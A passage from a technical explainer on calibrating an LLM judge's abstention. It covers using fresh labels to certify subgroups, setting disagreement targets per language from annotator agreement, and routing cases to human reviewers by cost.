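The user can't certify the repair with the search labels either. If she raises the topic's threshold until its disagreements disappear, she has fitted the threshold to those cases. Removing the topic from a larger group causes the same problem for the remaining cases, because she used the labels to choose which cases to leave out.

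Fresh labels solve both problems. The user searches one batch as freely as she likes, writes down a rule that can sort new cases into the groups she found, and collects new labels only for those groups. If she found five, she divides δ by five instead of 200, and each group needs at least 44 accepted labels instead of 79.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example of how misleading it can be to evaluate a method on its own groups. Its method sets thresholds for hospital patients according to which of their measurements are missing. On the groups its own rule selected, its coverage gap was slightly smaller than a rival method's (0.031 against 0.036). On a separate panel of groups for auditing, the ranking reversed, and its gap was 0.125 against the rival's 0.055. The smallest groups had only 65 patients, so part of each panel gap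 is noise.

### One target for every group

A 10% disagreement target is looser or stricter depending on how often a group's annotators agree. Suppose annotators pick the better answer 95% of the time in one language and 85% in another, independently of one another. A new annotator would disagree with the majority of three others on about 6% of cases in the first language and 19% in the second. The target therefore lets the judge do worse than a new annotator in the first language, but requires it to disagree with the majority about half as often as one in the second. In the second language, the judge will probably abstain on most cases, which then go to human reviewers who would miss the target themselves.

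The user could instead allow the judge to disagree with the majority as often as a new annotator does, which gives targets of 6% and 19%. This is a reasonable standard if people disagree because the questions are open. If they disagree because the annotators are rushed or badly trained, the language gets a weaker guarantee because its labelling is poor. A pilot in which annotators discuss their disagreements can help identify the cause. The pilot cases should stay out of the calibration set, so that the same labels aren't used to both set the target and test it.

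Costs suggest another way to choose. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) both count the reviewer's own errors as well as the price of a review. In the simplest case, every wrong verdict costs C, a review costs h, and the reviewer is wrong at rate e. A case should go to a reviewer if the judge's chance of being wrong, r, satisfies

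r > h/C + e

If a review costs 5% as much as a wrong verdict, the break-even disagreement rate is 10% in the language with careful annotators and 20% in the other. The added MT-Bench verdicts, with a disagreement rate of about 19%, should go to a reviewer in the first language and stay with the judge in the second. The rule applies to each case, so the average disagreement among accepted judgments will be below the break-even rate. The rule also needs a confidence score calibrated within each language, since an overconfident score would send too few cases to reviewers.

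When there are too few reviewers, sending them the cases with the largest expected saving, rC − h − eC, minimizes cost. A platform has to apply this rule within each language, because someone who reads only Spanish can't review Finnish cases. It then has to decide whether the remaining cases wait or get a verdict marked as having no guarantee.

Different targets also weaken the claim about the overall disagreement rate. With targets of 6% and 19%, that rate can rise to 19% if nearly all accepted judgments come from the language with the 19% target.
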